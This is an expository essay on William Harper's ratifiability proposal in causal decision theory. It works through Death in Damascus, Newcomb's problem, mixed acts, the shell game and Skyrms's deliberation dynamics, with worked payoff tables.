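# William Harper's "Decisions, Games and Equilibrium Solutions": choosing against a predictor

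## The problem Harper set out to solve

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Some problems fall between the two because they involve a predictor, someone or something that forecasts your choice and sets the payoffs before you act. Your act cannot causally affect the predictor. In the 1980s William Harper, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, argued that a choice against a predictor, like a move in a game, should still be best once you know you have made it. He worked on the connection between the two theories in a series of papers that extends to *Decisions, Games and Equilibrium Solutions* (1989).

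The standard example is Death in Damascus, from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. The man says he thought Death would be looking in Damascus. Death replies that he had looked surprised because he already knew he was to find the man in Aleppo. The web page *Death in Damascus*, which transcribes the passage, traces the tale to Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, by way of John O'Hara's 1934 novel *Appointment in Samarra*.

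Allan Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by adding facts the man knows. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly lists the city he will be in at the appointed time. Highly reliable predictions determine the entries weeks in advance, so nothing the man does now can change tomorrow's entry. But staying in Damascus would be strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, and riding to Aleppo would be strong evidence that it lists Aleppo. Whichever city he chooses, he gains a reason to think the other is safer.

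### Two ways of valuing an option

A utility is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gives meeting Death a utility of −100 and a reprieve a utility of 0:

| | Death looks in Damascus | Death looks in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

The man controls the row and does not know the column. Decision theorists handle this with expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities an option might bring. They disagree about which probability to use.

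Evidential expected utility, which Gibbard and Harper called V, weights each state of the world by how likely it is given that you choose the option. Causal expected utility, which they called U, weights each state by how likely you think it is, where your act cannot influence the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes V as news value (how good a sign the act is) and U as efficacy in attaining your goals. Gibbard and Harper defined U through counterfactuals of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen", developing a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. This definition agrees with the earlier description of U because, where the act has no influence on a state, the probability that the state would obtain if you acted is just the probability that it obtains.

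V and U usually rank options in the same way. Studying for an exam, for example, is a sign that you will pass and also helps you pass. But V and U can rank options differently when a predictor is involved. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, you may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take that box alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose that the forecast is 99% likely to be right whichever you choose, and that utility equals dollars. The evidential expected utility is then 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. The causal calculation uses q, the probability you now give to the million being there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is better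 by 1,000 whatever q is. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box end up richer, and causal theorists answer that those people would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both.

Causal decision theory gives steady advice in Newcomb's problem but not in Death in Damascus. The evidential calculation gives about −100 for each city, so the two options are equally terrible. On the causal calculation, if the man thinks there is a 70% chance that Death will look in Damascus, staying there is worth −70 and going to Aleppo is worth −30, so he should go. But once he inclines towards Aleppo, he has evidence that Death will look there. The 70% falls, and before long staying has the higher value and the advice reverses. Some critics, including Reed Richter, took such cases as a reason to prefer the evidential theory. Harper answers Richter in the 1986 paper.

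Harper also had to answer a second complaint, that causal decision theory relied on ideas many philosophers distrusted. Gibbard and Harper had used counterfactuals, Jordan Howard Sobel had used hypotheses about objective chances, and Lewis and Brian Skyrms had used hypotheses about what a person can and cannot influence. Harper said these ideas looked "spooky" to critics. In his 1986 paper, he proposed that game theory, which hardly anyone found spooky, already has what is needed to answer both complaints.

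### Choices as moves in a game

In a two-player matrix game, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and neither pick can influence the other. Each cell lists what the two players get, row player first. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Harper uses this game to connect these ideas to the two kinds of expected utility:

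| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 10 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 10, 1 | 2, 10 |

Bottom is better for the row player whichever column the column player picks (10 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0). The column player's best response to Bottom is Right. So Bottom and Right form the only equilibrium, and the row player gets 2.

Suppose you are the row player and are certain that your opponent will make a best response to whatever you choose. You expect Left if you play Top and Right if you play Bottom, so your evidential expected utility is 3 for Top and 2 for Bottom. The evidential theory therefore recommends Top, which no game theorist would recommend. If p is your probability for Left, the causal expected utility of Top is 3p and that of Bottom is 2 + 8p. Bottom's is higher for every p, so the causal theory recommends Bottom, in agreement with the equilibrium.

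A defender of the evidential theory can reply that if you are certain your opponent's move will fit yours, two of the four cells will never come up, so you are choosing between 3 and 2. Harper answers that being certain which cells will come up doesn't make your opponent's move depend on yours. To reduce the table to two cells, the objective chance of Left would have to be 1 if you play Top and 0 if you play Bottom, and the rules of a matrix game forbid that because the players choose independently. Harper says the same about Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where several writers had argued that the choice reduces to a million or a thousand. His answer establishes that causal expected utility fits the assumptions of game theory and that evidential expected utility does not. It has less force against someone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that person can doubt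 the game theorist's advice on the same grounds.

The game above has an equilibrium in pure options, the plain acts available to each player. Many games have none. In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. Even wins Odd's penny if the coins match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ:

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
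| Even: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell the loser would have done better with the other side of the coin, so no cell is an equilibrium. Game theorists therefore allow mixed acts (or mixed strategies), in which a player picks among the pure options at random with fixed probabilities. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even can expect 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These are equal only when q is one half. At any other q, Even has a single best reply, and Odd would then want to change q. The same calculation with the roles exchanged gives one half for Even too. So in the only Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability one half and expect to break even. Neither would gain or lose by changing strategy alone.

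Death in Damascus has the same structure. Death, like Even, wants a match, and the man, like Odd, wants a mismatch. Other writers also set out such problems as tables. Paul Weirich's *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), for instance, has a row for each option and a column for each prediction, but the entries are payoffs to the chooser alone. Harper treats Death as an opponent in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. This adds something to the original story, in which Death merely keeps an appointment, and some of the later difficulties depend on what the predictor is supposed to want. But it lets Harper explain the instability in a familiar way. "Show heads" is a poor plan against an opponent who expects heads, and nobody considers that a flaw in game theory. Harper saw the man's trouble with either city as trouble of the same kind.

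Mixed acts are also Harper's answer to the charge of spookiness. Each mixed strategy open to your opponent fixes an objective chance for each of the opponent's pure options, so the list of those strategies is already a list of chance hypotheses. You do not know which of them is true, and you spread your belief over them. To value an option A, Harper takes each move B that the opponent could make, finds the chance of B given A under each hypothesis, and averages those chances according to your degrees of belief in the hypotheses. He then multiplies the result by the utility of A against B, and adds up over all the moves. Since the players choose independently, the chance of B given A is the same as the chance of B under every hypothesis. The average is then nothing more than your own probability that the opponent will do B, and the whole expression shrinks to

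U(A) = Σ P(B) × u(A, B)

where the sum runs over the opponent's pure options. This is causal expected utility, and it contains no counterfactuals.

### The 1989 paper and the work that led to it

*Decisions, Games and Equilibrium Solutions* appeared in the second volume of *PSA 1988*, the proceedings of the Philosophy of Science Association's 1988 meeting, in the part on decision and game theory. The paper opens with the question of where the numbers in a game table come from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, derived utilities from a person's preferences among gambles. A set of numbers represents those preferences if and only if the person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility, computed from the probabilities stated in the gamble, is higher. Multiplying all the numbers by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to each,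 represents the preferences equally well and preserves the ratios of differences between utilities.

This matters because a mixed act is a gamble, and a ranking of outcomes is not enough to value a gamble. Suppose that the man could also survive but lose a hand. He ranks a reprieve first, losing a hand second and death last. The ranking doesn't determine whether he would give up the hand to avoid a coin toss between reprieve and death. If he is indifferent between losing the hand and a gamble with an 80% chance of reprieve and a 20% chance of death, then the loss has a utility of −20 on Harper's scale. The coin toss has a utility of −50, so he should give up the hand. Another man with the same ranking might be indifferent at a 30% chance of reprieve. For him the loss would have a utility of −70, so he should take the coin toss. Maschler, Solan and Zamir write in *Utility theory* that the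 main feature of these utilities is that they are linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. This is why the utility of a mixed act is the weighted average of the utilities of its pure options.

Harper came to the problem through the logic of conditionals. In *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, Harper (2022) recalls a conference on decision theory in spring 1975, when Gibbard was a guest at his home. After a talk by Richard Jeffrey, Harper raised a result of Lewis's about the probabilities of conditionals, and the organisers made room for a session on it. Harper and Gibbard discussed it that evening and drafted a joint presentation. Harper gives Gibbard far more of the credit for the resulting paper, which circulated as a Northwestern University discussion paper in January 1976 and appeared in the conference volume in 1978. The free online draft does not include Death in Damascus,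 so Gibbard and Harper seem to have added the story before publication.

In 1983 Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning roughly that it still looks best on the assumption that you have made it. Skyrms, in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990), describes this as bringing an equilibrium concept into the theory of individual choice. Harper adopted the requirement in causal decision theory, first in *Ratifiability and Causal Decision Theory* (1985) and then in the 1986 paper, published in *Erkenntnis*. The 1985 paper is a set of comments on papers by Ellery Eells and Teddy Seidenfeld for the association's 1984 meeting. Weirich, in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, credits the proposal to Harper's two papers and calls it one of the most elegant ways of handling unstable decisions, but objects to it.

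By 1986 Harper also had a manuscript called "Causal Decision Theory and Game Theory", probably an early form of his 1988 chapter on that subject. In it he replied to Edward McClennen, who had argued that game theory is inconsistent with its own foundations in decision theory. The problem was weak equilibria, in which a player has another strategy that would do just as well, as both players do in matching pennies. Harper reports that the manuscript shows how reasoning about best responses can still support a commitment to such an equilibrium. The 1989 paper came later, but the detailed account of Harper's method in this report rests on the 1986 paper.

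## Testing whether a choice survives being made

Jeffrey's advice was to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". He wanted to keep the evidential theory, which needs no causal ideas, and still get the right answer when an act is only a sign of something good. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) explains how Jeffrey applied the advice to a prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each serves 4 years. If neither does, each serves 1. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 10. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does. But if his choice is a strong clue to the other's, then under the evidential theory he should stay silent, because he expects to serve 1 year if he stays silent and 4 if he confesses.

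Jeffrey separated the decision from the act that carries it out. He assumed that your decision is evidence of what the other prisoner does, and that a slip in carrying it out would give you no further evidence about him. If you suppose you have decided to confess, you expect him to confess too. You would then get 4 years by confessing and 10 by staying silent, so the decision to confess is ratifiable. The decision to stay silent is not ratifiable, because if you suppose you have made it, you expect him to stay silent too, and you would get 1 year by staying silent but none by confessing.

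Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which this fails. Suppose that whatever might stop you from carrying out your decision would probably affect the other prisoner in the same way. If you have decided to confess, ending up silent would suggest that he is silent too, and 1 year is better than 4. Confessing now fails the test, and silence passes it. Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right, and by 1983 he no longer believed that his test would always find the right act.

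Harper kept Jeffrey's idea but compared the options by causal expected utility. He calls an option ratifiable if, assuming you have chosen it, no alternative has a higher causal expected utility. This deals with van Fraassen's variant. Assuming that you confess, you expect the other prisoner to confess, and you hold that expectation fixed when you ask how silence would have turned out. Confessing gets you 4 years and silence would have got you 10, so confessing is ratifiable.

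### The steps of the test

1. Write your options as the rows of a table and the predictor's possible forecasts as the columns, with your utility for each outcome in the cells.
2. Check that your act cannot causally affect the forecast.
3. Suppose that you have chosen option A. Using the probabilities you would then give to the forecasts, calculate the causal expected utility of A and of every alternative.
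4. Keep A if no alternative does better. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each option.
5. Among the options you have kept, take the one with the highest causal expected utility according to the probabilities you have now, before supposing any choice.

The calculation in step 3 is

U_A(A′) = Σ P(Bᵢ | A) × u(A′, Bᵢ)

where the sum runs over the forecasts Bᵢ, and P(Bᵢ | A) is how likely you think forecast Bᵢ is given that you choose A. Option A is ratifiable if and only if U_A(A) is at least as high as U_A(A′) for every alternative A′.

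The formula may look inconsistent, because supposing A changes your probabilities but switching to A′ does not change them back. Harper justifies this with his chance hypotheses about the other player. Learning your own choice can change how credible each hypothesis is, but it cannot change the chances within a hypothesis.

Suppose, for example, that the man in Damascus considers only two hypotheses, which he initially thinks equally likely. Death has a 90% chance of looking in Damascus on the first and a 10% chance on the second. If the man supposes that he will stay, he becomes 95% confident in the first, so his probability that Death looks in Damascus is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. He still uses 86% to evaluate riding to Aleppo instead, because riding would not change the chance in either hypothesis. On the supposition that he stays, staying is worth −86 and riding −14.

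Step 2 matters because, if Death could wait and see which road the man took, the chances would differ from row to row and the formula would no longer apply. Harper stipulates that Death does not cheat in this way. Death may have already chosen, based on an accurate reading of the man's character and circumstances.

### Running the test

In Harper's game with Top and Bottom, you are again certain that your opponent will answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right. The table gives the results for this game, for Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable forecast, and for Death in Damascus with a forecast that is almost certain to be right.

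| Option supposed | Its value | Value of the alternative | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 10 | No |
| Bottom | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Take one box | 990,000 | 991,000 | No |
| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Stay in Damascus | about −100 | about 0 | No |
| Go to Aleppo | about −100 | about 0 | No |

The second column also lists each option's evidential expected utility. Under the evidential theory, the row player compares Top's 3 with Bottom's 2, but under Harper's test the row player compares the 3 with the 10 that Bottom would yield against Left. The column player can reason the same way. If she supposes she plays Left, she expects Bottom, which gives her 1 when Right would have given her 10. If she supposes she plays Right, she expects Bottom again and has no reason to change. The game's equilibrium, Bottom and Right, is therefore also the only stable pair.

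Harper concludes that game theory needs two kinds of supposition. To learn what your opponent will do if you play Top, you have to reason backwards from your choice to whatever led her to expect it. This is an evidential supposition, and without it you could not conclude that she plays Left. To learn what you would then get from Bottom, you have to hold Left fixed and change only your move, which is a causal supposition. If you reasoned backwards a second time, you would replace Left with Right and return to comparing 3 with 2.

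Harper prefers to make the point with this game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who always makes a best response will confess whatever you do. Your choice is then no evidence of hers, so you should confess under both the evidential and causal theories.

In Death in Damascus both plain options fail, even when the cities are not tied. Harper breaks the tie by adding 5 to the value of staying in Damascus, because the man could visit his mother. The evidential theory now recommends Damascus, at about −95 against −100. But if the man supposes that he stays, going to Aleppo is still worth about 0, and if he supposes that he goes, staying is worth about 5. If Death is equally reliable whichever city the man chooses, Death only has to be right more than 52.5% of the time for both options to fail.

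The test needs step 5 because a problem can have several ratifiable options. Sobel describes someone in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The cinema flashes a subliminal signal whenever there is popcorn, and only then. The person expects to go for popcorn only if influenced by the signal, so going would be strong evidence that there is some. Going is very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Staying put is bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there is none. Sobel used the case against Jeffrey's version of the test, which can accept going and reject staying. On Harper's version both options pass, since each looks best given the evidence it would provide. Step 5 then uses the person's present belief that there is almost certainly no popcorn. Staying put comes out best on that belief, and Sobel considers it the only sensible choice.

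### When a ratifiable option is part of a Nash equilibrium

An option A is ratifiable when it is a best response to the moves you would expect from your opponent if you chose A. Together, A and this expected mixture of moves form a Nash equilibrium if and only if A is ratifiable and every move you think possible, given A, is a best response to A. You and your opponent actually play that equilibrium only if your opponent uses the mixture you expect.

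Harper's row player meets the condition on beliefs by being certain that the opponent will make a best response. Without such a belief, an option can be ratifiable without being part of an equilibrium. For example, if Even in matching pennies is convinced that Odd will show heads whatever Even does, then heads is ratifiable for Even, but Odd would do better by switching to tails. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable, but the story gives the predictor no utilities, so there is no equilibrium unless someone specifies them.

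In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what players need to know to reach a Nash equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows his own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, their choices are a Nash equilibrium. Nobody needs to know that the others know this. But players usually have to choose without knowing what the others have chosen, so a second result uses their conjectures, the probabilities each gives to the other's moves. In a two-player game, if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. If Colin thinks that Rowena might make a certain move, and knows that she is rational and what she expects of him, that move must be a best response to what she expects. The same holds with the roles exchanged.

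These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. The original story of Death in Damascus does not provide enough information to meet them. The man knows that Death predicts well, but he would also have to know what Death wants and how likely Death thinks he is to choose each city.

### What self-knowledge adds

Skyrms considers a person who is about to receive some evidence, will update her beliefs on it, and will then choose an option with the highest expected utility. (His formula for expected utility agrees with the causal one here because her acts do not influence the states.) She knows all this in advance, and she knows which option she would choose after each possible piece of evidence. Skyrms proves, in what he calls the ratifiability lemma, that she can already be certain of choosing an option that is ratifiable by her present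 beliefs.

The proof relies on averaging. Suppose there are three possible weather forecasts, and she would take an umbrella after two of them. Learning only that she will take the umbrella is the same as learning that she will hear one of those two forecasts. The umbrella is her best option after either, so it is also best on the average of the two. It is therefore best on the assumption that she takes it, which is what ratifiability requires. The evidence could also be just the result of further thought.

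The lemma's assumptions have strong consequences. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option, so someone with the self-knowledge the lemma assumes must be certain from the start that she will take both. When no option is ratifiable, nobody can have that self-knowledge.

Skyrms found the same reasoning at work in Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, which does not treat ratifiability as a separate idea. To define a correlated equilibrium, Aumann imagines that chance draws a combination of moves and privately suggests to each player his own part in it. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by departing from his suggestion while the others follow theirs. One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

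| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A random draw picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability one third. If a driver's suggested move is to swerve, he thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving is then worth 4 and going straight 3.5, so he swerves. If his suggested move is to go straight, he knows the other will swerve, so going straight is worth 7 and swerving 6. Each driver's expected payoff is 5, compared with 4⅔ in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. Each driver's comparison of his two moves has the same form as Harper's test, with the suggested move in place of the supposed choice.

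Aumann proved that players will be in a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected utility. Players have a common prior when differences between their probabilities come only from differences in their information. An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Skyrms reaches Aumann's result, and then Nash equilibrium, by adding assumptions one at a time. If every player has the self-knowledge the lemma requires, each is certain to choose a ratifiable option, and together they are in a subjective correlated equilibrium, where each player judges by his own probabilities. If they also share the same probabilities, the equilibrium is objective, as in Aumann's theorem. If, in addition, they already know what they are going to do, it is a Nash equilibrium.

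Much depends on the players sharing the same probabilities. Aumann gives a zero-sum game in which the row player wins 1 and the column player loses 1 if both make their only sensible move. Yet the game also has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which neither player makes that move and each expects to win 3. Both choose ratifiable options, but their expectations cannot both be right, because one player's gain is the other's loss. We therefore can't predict much about how a game will turn out from ratifiability alone.

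Aumann also considers how your own choice could tell you anything about other people's. He answers that you learn from the information that led you to the choice, and the choice merely reflects it. This fits Harper's description of Death, who has read the same character and circumstances that now lead the man to his decision.

### Whether the test should override plain maximisation

Unlike ordinary causal decision theory, Harper's rule has you discard the options that are not ratifiable before you compare the rest by their present causal expected utility. You may therefore discard the option with the highest present value. Harper calls this the radical part of his proposal. His reason is that committing to an unratifiable option immediately gives you evidence that the commitment is irrational.

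Skyrms proves a result that partly supports this. Suppose your probabilities for the states, given each act, change without sudden jumps during deliberation. If the act you choose stays ratifiable until you are certain of it, then it has the highest causal expected utility at that moment, so no other option will look better when you act. The result does not show that you should give up an option that looks better now for a ratifiable one. Skyrms himself thought that expected utility was the simplest standard for a choice, and that ratifiability mattered more for the questions it had raised.

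Wlodzimierz Rabinowicz defended plain maximisation more firmly. In a 1985 paper that Harper called excellent and quite fair, Rabinowicz allowed that stability should count for something. In *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), he withdrew that concession, arguing that stability gives a person no reason for or against an option. In *Stable and Retrievable Options* (1989), he described attention to stability as a form of "wishful acting". He also argued that it conflicts with a condition he called indifference, which says that two acts are equally worth choosing if they would lead to the same outcomes in every state of the world.

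In a variation on Death in Damascus that illustrates both complaints, the man can ride to Aleppo on a camel or a donkey. Death foresees camel journeys but not donkey journeys, so taking the camel is strong evidence that the appointment book lists Aleppo, and taking the donkey is strong evidence that it lists Damascus. The man has been expecting to take the camel and is 70% sure that the book lists Aleppo. Staying is now worth −30 and riding either animal is worth −70, but Harper's rule selects the donkey because it is the only ratifiable option. The camel is not ratifiable, even though both animals would bring him to the same fate whatever the book says.

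Harper could reply that once the man is on the donkey, he has good evidence that Damascus is the dangerous city, and no reason to turn back. Rabinowicz objects that this evidence comes too late to justify the choice. The entry is already in the book, and the man picks the donkey over the camel only because it would be better news. Causal theorists make much the same complaint about taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so the objection is awkward for Harper. Harper himself argues that the conflict with plain maximisation is often less severe than it looks, because a person who can choose a mixed act may have a better ratifiable option than any of the plain ones.

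## Finding a mixed act when no plain option passes

The man in Damascus could also toss a coin, staying if it lands heads and riding to Aleppo if it lands tails. Harper treats this mixed act as another option with its own row in the table.

Harper assumes that Death can foresee which mixed act the man chooses but not how the coin will land. He assumes the same if the randomness comes from the man's own mind. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) distinguishes such predictors from those who also foresee the final act, against whom a coin would not help.

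### Solving for the mixture

The value of a mixed act is an average of the values of the pure options it might select. It therefore passes Harper's test if and only if those options are all equally good and no other option is better, given the forecasts you would expect if you chose that act. Otherwise, you would gain by taking the best option directly.

You can find such an act in two steps. First, you work out which probabilities for the forecasts would make the options equally good. These depend only on your payoffs. Then you look for a mixed act that would lead you to expect those forecasts, which depends on the predictor. The second step is easy with a matching predictor, one you expect to predict each option with the same probability your mixed act gives it. For example, the perfect predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*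 (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as a program's policy selects it.

In Death in Damascus, let x be the chance that the man stays in Damascus. If Death is also there with chance x, staying is worth −100x and going to Aleppo is worth −100(1 − x). These are equal when x is one half, so the man should toss a fair coin. Tossing the coin is worth −50, while he expects about −100 if he picks a city himself.

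Harper reaches the same answer by treating Death as an opponent who makes a best response. If the man had a 60% chance of staying in Damascus, Death would certainly go there, and the man's expected payoff would be −60. Any other uneven split would also give him less than the −50 he can expect from an even split, wherever Death goes.

Richter's example against causal decision theory involves a partner instead of an enemy. You and your partner choose separately, and you both receive the amount in the table:

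| | Partner takes the first option | Partner takes the second option |
|---|---|---|
| You take the first option | 10 | 100 |
| You take the second option | 100 | −1000 |

You expect your partner to choose as you do. Richter thought you should take the first option to avoid losing 1000, but neither pure option is ratifiable. If you suppose you take the first option, you expect 10 but would have got 100 from the second. If you suppose you take the second, you expect −1000 but would have got 100 from the first.

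Harper assumes your partner will match your mixed acts too. If you take the first option with chance x, that option is worth 10x + 100(1 − x), or 100 − 90x. The second is worth 100x − 1000(1 − x), or 1100x − 1000. They are equal when x is 110/119 (about 0.9244), and each is worth about 16.8. This is more than the 10 you would expect from Richter's choice, and the chance of the disastrous outcome is less than 0.6%.

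The two chance devices must be independent for this to work. If your partner's device always gave the same result as yours, the mixed act would be worth about −66.

### The shell game

Skyrms invented a harder case for Harper, in which one pure option passes the test but looks like a bad choice. You may take one of three shells and keep the money under it. A very good predictor has already placed the money according to which shell you were expected to take:

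| | Predicts shell 1 | Predicts shell 2 | Predicts shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take shell 2 | 0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | 0 | $100 | $20 |

Utility here equals dollars. If you suppose you take shell 2, you expect $10 and would have got $100 from shell 3. If you suppose you take shell 3, you expect $20 and would have got $200 from shell 2. Only shell 1 passes, because if the predictor expected you to take it, there is nothing under the other two. With only pure options available, following Harper's rule means taking shell 1 and getting ten cents.

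Plain maximisation would recommend shell 1 only if you were almost certain that the predictor had forecast it. Let p be your probability for that forecast, and let q be the share of the remaining probability that you give to a forecast of shell 2. The values are then:

- Shell 1: 0.1p
- Shell 2: (1 − p)(200 − 190q)
- Shell 3: (1 − p)(20 + 80q)

Shell 1 needs the lowest p to match the other shells when shells 2 and 3 are equally good, since any other q would make one of them better. They are equal when q is 2/3, and each is then worth about 73.33(1 − p). Shell 1 is at least as good only if 0.1p ≥ 73.33(1 − p), so p must be at least 0.9986, the threshold Harper gives. For other values of q the threshold is higher, up to 0.9995 if all the remaining probability is on shell 3.

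The same calculation leads to a ratifiable mixed act. If you take shell 2 with chance 2/3 and shell 3 with chance 1/3, and the predictor matches these chances, shells 2 and 3 are each worth about $73.33 and shell 1 is worth nothing, so the mixed act passes. Under Harper's rule, you then compare it with shell 1 using your present beliefs. If you now think the three forecasts are equally likely, the mixed act is worth $60 and shell 1 is worth about three cents.

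Shell 2 is worth $70 on those beliefs, so the rule still conflicts with plain maximisation. But you give up only $10 of present value by following the rule, instead of nearly $70. Being able to randomise therefore reduces the conflict, as Harper claimed.

### How deliberation reaches the mixture

Skyrms's model of deliberation offers another way to reach these mixtures. Harper (1993) explains in *Dynamic Deliberation* that the model represents your indecision by the probabilities you currently give to your acts. The value of the status quo is the expected utility of the mixed act with those probabilities. At each stage, you compare your acts with the status quo, revise these probabilities, and update your beliefs about the forecast to fit.

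Skyrms requires that the rule for revising your probabilities "seek the good". It may raise the probability of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts. One rule of this kind, based on a construction John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, is

new P(A) = (k × P(A) + C(A)) / (k + Σ C)

Here C(A) is the amount by which act A is better than the status quo, or zero if it is no better, and Σ C is the sum of these amounts over all the acts. The number k measures caution, so the higher it is, the more slowly you move towards an act that looks attractive.

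Suppose the man in Damascus begins with a 60% probability of staying and expects Death to match it. Staying is worth −60, going −40, and the status quo −52, so going is better than the status quo by 12. With k at 100, the probability of staying falls to about 54%, then to 52%, and it approaches 50%. At 50%, both cities are worth −50, and further reasoning does not move him towards any option. This state of belief about his own choice is called a deliberation fixed point.

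But the man has to be cautious enough. With k at 10, the first revision takes him from 60% to 27% and the second to 83%, and he keeps swinging back and forth. Khan (2023) describes a continuous version that avoids such jumps in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. The probability of an act changes in proportion to the difference in expected utility, and stops changing when the two acts are equally good.

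In Richter's problem, the fixed point gives the first option a probability of 0.9244. In the shell game, if you start with one third on each shell and set k to 100, your probabilities after one stage are about 24%, 49% and 27%. The probability of shell 1 then gradually falls toward zero, and you approach 2/3 on shell 2 and 1/3 on shell 3. Harper says you will converge to this mix if your initial probability for a forecast of shell 1 is below 0.9986.

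That threshold corresponds to a third ratifiable option, which Harper does not mention. Against a matching predictor, you could take shell 1 with chance 0.9986 and split the remaining chance two to one between shells 2 and 3. All three shells would then be worth about ten cents. This mix is also a fixed point, but a small increase in the chance of shells 2 and 3 would make them more attractive, and deliberation would move you further from the mix.

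A fixed point is a state of belief, and treating it as a mixed act requires a further assumption. Harper argues that if a person's reasoning controls his intentions, he has reasoned himself into being a chance device. If someone forced him to choose, or he chose on a whim, he would carry out the mixed act without a coin. Skyrms was less comfortable with leaving a choice to chance. Khan describes the person in his model as still undecided, because only pure acts are available to her. But in James Joyce's version of the theory, she can choose the mixed act if she has a suitable chance device.

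Some computer programs that learn by trial and error also settle on ratifiable mixtures. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, tested a version of Death in Damascus in which escape is worth 10, meeting Death in Damascus is worth 0, and meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the program. The only ratifiable mixture goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Programs that favoured the acts with higher estimated values reliably learned this mixture if they reduced their experimentation slowly enough.

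Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable mixture always exists if the payoffs vary continuously with the program's probabilities. But they constructed a three-act problem in which programs of this kind almost surely never settle, even though choosing each act equally often is ratifiable. So gradual adjustment may not find a ratifiable mixture even when one exists.

### Predictors who want to be right

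The answers change if the predictor doesn't match the chances in the mixed act. A success-seeking predictor is one you treat as a player who cares only about predicting correctly. Such a predictor would always forecast shell 2 for someone who takes it with chance 2/3. Shell 3 would then be worth $100 and the mixed act only $40, so the mixed act would fail.

Weirich gives the solution for this predictor in the notes to *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*. You take shell 2 or shell 3 with probability 1/2 each, and the predictor forecasts shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. Your even split makes both forecasts equally likely to be right, so the predictor is willing to mix them. The predictor's split makes both shells worth $73.33 to you, so you are willing to mix them too.

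A half-and-half mixture of shells 2 and 3 fails Harper's test against a matching predictor, because shell 2 would then be worth $105 and shell 3 only $60. The mixture would be worth the average, $82.50, which is more than the ratifiable mixture is worth. An evidential theorist would choose shell 2 with a probability of about 48%, and could object that Harper's test costs you about $9. As in Newcomb's problem, the option that pays best on average against an accurate predictor is not ratifiable.

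The table compares the two kinds of predictor in four problems. One is Skyrms's Mean Demon. If the forecast is correct, you lose 50 for choosing the first act and 100 for choosing the second. If it is incorrect, you lose nothing. Another is Harper's variant with 5 added to the value of staying in Damascus.

| Problem | Chance of | Matching predictor | Success-seeking predictor | Value of the mixed act |
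|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell game | Shell 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 73.3 |
| Mean Demon | First act | 2/3 | 1/2 | −33.3 |
| Death in Damascus | Staying | 1/2 | 1/2 | −50 |
| Death in Damascus with 5 added | Staying | 0.525 | 1/2 | −47.5 |

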